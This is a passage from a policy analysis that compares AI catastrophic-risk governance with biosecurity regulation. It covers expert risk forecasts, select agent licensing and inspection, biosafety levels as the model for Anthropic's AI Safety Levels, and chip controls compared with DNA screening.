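These percentages can't be ranked against each other because the participants answered about different events and periods. Saeri and colleagues also put biological weapons, other weapons and cyberattacks in a single category, so their study doesn't show which of these the experts fear most. Financial losses could reach the catastrophic level without any deaths. If Anterola and colleagues are right that cybercrime costs $67.9 billion a year, losses would reach $100 billion in about eighteen months.

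The 21% is also a mean, so a few very worried experts can raise it. If nine experts say 5% and one says 80%, the mean is 12.5%, but the median, or middle answer, is still 5%. Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. They reported medians for a different question, about who should deal with the risks, and developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly all 24 risks.

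FRI's 2025 question fits the expected-harm approach better, because participants estimated the risk both with and without a specified AI ability. Assuming only the minimum 100,000 deaths, the increase in yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% raises the expected toll from 300 to 1,500 a year. The median expert thought compulsory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would bring the yearly risk down to 0.4%. Nobody has fully tried these safeguards, but the estimate suggests that the experts did not regard the added risk as inevitable.

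### Selection and overtaken forecasts

Risk estimates can depend more on who makes them than on which technology is being assessed. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI was about eight times as high as superforecasters'. For engineered pathogens, biology experts' estimate was 100 times as high as superforecasters'. Months of structured debate did little to narrow these gaps. Experts and superforecasters both rated AI as a greater extinction risk than engineered pathogens, but different experts assessed each risk, so the experts' ranking may partly reflect who chooses to work in each field.

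Saeri and colleagues had a similar problem. Only 20% of the people they invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey, and others volunteered through a public form, so people who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, which makes their answers better informed but possibly more alarmed. Superforecasters may be less attached to any one danger, but they built their track records on questions that resolve much sooner than 2100. Neither group has been able to learn from feedback on rare catastrophes.

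AI has already reached some milestones years earlier than forecasters expected. In 2022, the median superforecaster expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In FRI's later study, most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the chosen test until after 2030. Follow-up testing found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

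The experts gave the 1.5% figure for the yearly risk of a large epidemic when they thought the test result was years away, and they may have assumed that other abilities would arrive with it. The figure may therefore not describe the risk since the result. In Active Site's laboratory trial, most novices failed even with access to o3. The early test result is strong evidence that experts underestimated progress on tests, but weaker evidence that they underestimated the danger. To find out what the experts believe now that they know both results, FRI would have to ask them again.

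RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024) examined six hazards and found some of them hard to quantify: AI, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. Geologists can estimate how often huge eruptions occur from the traces they leave, but advanced AI has no such record, and past natural pandemics are an uncertain guide to engineered ones. A single ranking of all six would hide this difference in evidence. A government can still act on a poorly measured risk, but it should expect to revise the estimate more often.

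### Licensing and inspection

The select agent programme is an attractive model for AI because it controls a few dangerous activities without licensing a whole field. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that about 300 organisations were registered in 2016. Inspectors visit before an organisation is registered and before its registration is renewed every three years, with at least one check in between. Between 2003 and 2016, officials suspended or revoked ten registrations after serious violations. From 2014 to 2021, they received 113 requests for experiments that might need special permission, decided that 20 needed it, and refused 8.

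These figures show that officials use their powers, but not how many accidents or thefts this prevented. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the programme effective partly because three former officials said it was. One of them now works at a laboratory subject to inspection, which makes her support more persuasive, but former officials are still likely to think well of a system they helped to run. The programme also burdens researchers. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations, and about 40% had spent research money on security upgrades.

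The analogy is strongest for the conduct of large AI developers. Few companies train frontier models, so a regulator could license each one and check how it protects model weights, responds to alarms and supervises internal tests. Unannounced visits would be especially useful. In the select agent programme, inspectors find more high-risk violations on unannounced visits than on scheduled ones, because laboratories can prepare for scheduled ones.

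The comparison fails when regulators have to decide what counts as dangerous. Biologists usually know which microbe they have, but AI developers may not know what a model can do even after testing it. Biologists face the same difficulty with organisms that don't yet exist. In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council considered identifying dangerous agents by the properties encoded in their DNA instead of by name. It concluded that it would be decades before scientists could predict those properties reliably enough for regulation. It also warned that a method for predicting whether an agent is dangerous could help someone design a dangerous one.

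Canada's system may be a better model. Laboratories need a licence for most work with human pathogens, and research laboratories must plan for dual-use risks, including those from engineered microbes. Canada keeps a list of agents that need much stricter security, but these account for only 0.2% of regulated work. An AI regulator could require basic risk planning from many developers and reserve intensive checks for a few. It would still need inspectors with good judgement. Most US select agent inspectors have relevant advanced degrees, but governments have struggled to hire AI specialists.

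Liability could instead push inspectors towards checklists. A former official told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the US health agency feared being blamed if it assessed a risk wrongly. With a checklist, it could say that the laboratory should have followed the rules. AI regulators would have the same reason to prefer simple lists, even where assessing the danger requires judgement.

Licensing can also be too slow for AI. One researcher at the former official's laboratory expected to wait about a year for a registration, and an AI company may release several models in that time. Licensing the company makes more sense than licensing each model from scratch. A regulator can order a laboratory to immediately stop using a biological agent, and it could order a company to switch off a model on its servers. However, revoking the company's licence would not remove copies of model weights it had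 already published.

### Safety levels

US laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, while level 4 is for agents such as Ebola virus and requires sealed facilities and other strict precautions. In 2023, Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on this system, with stronger security and safeguards required as its models became more capable.

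Safety levels, an idea borrowed from biology, are useful because a company that decides on its precautions before a model becomes dangerous is less likely to talk itself out of them later. With levels, a company also doesn't have to apply the strictest precautions to every model, just as a laboratory that studies baker's yeast doesn't need an airlock.

Biosafety officials usually begin with a known microbe and can consider how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. An AI developer has to use imperfect tests to infer which safety level a model needs. A high biosafety level is also meant to keep an organism inside the building, whereas Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and sold access to the model at the same time. The safeguards were meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights and customers from getting help with weapons.

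The levels also differ in who controls them. Federal health agencies publish the US biosafety handbook, which is advisory, but select agent inspectors turn parts of it into enforceable checklists. Anthropic wrote its own levels and can rewrite them, even where state law requires it to follow its published framework. The most useful lesson from biology for AI may be that people outside the company should write the minimum standard.

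### Control of physical inputs

In biology, regulators can control microbes, synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. For AI, the closest equivalents are advanced chips and the data centres that house them. The analogy holds while a developer is training a frontier model, because large training runs need so many chips that a few suppliers and data centres could check who is buying them, much as DNA companies check their customers.

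The other half of DNA screening, in which a supplier compares an order with sequences from dangerous organisms, has no good counterpart in AI. A chip has no sequence to compare, and the same chips can train a translation service or a model that finds flaws in hospital software. A data centre could measure how much computing a customer used, but that check would have the same limits as a compute threshold.

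Chip controls also apply earlier than DNA screening, often months before a model exists. DNA screening happens when someone is trying to turn a design into something physical. Once someone has copied a model's finished weights, they can run it on much less hardware than was needed to train it. Chip controls can therefore limit who builds the largest models, but they protect much less against misuse of existing models.
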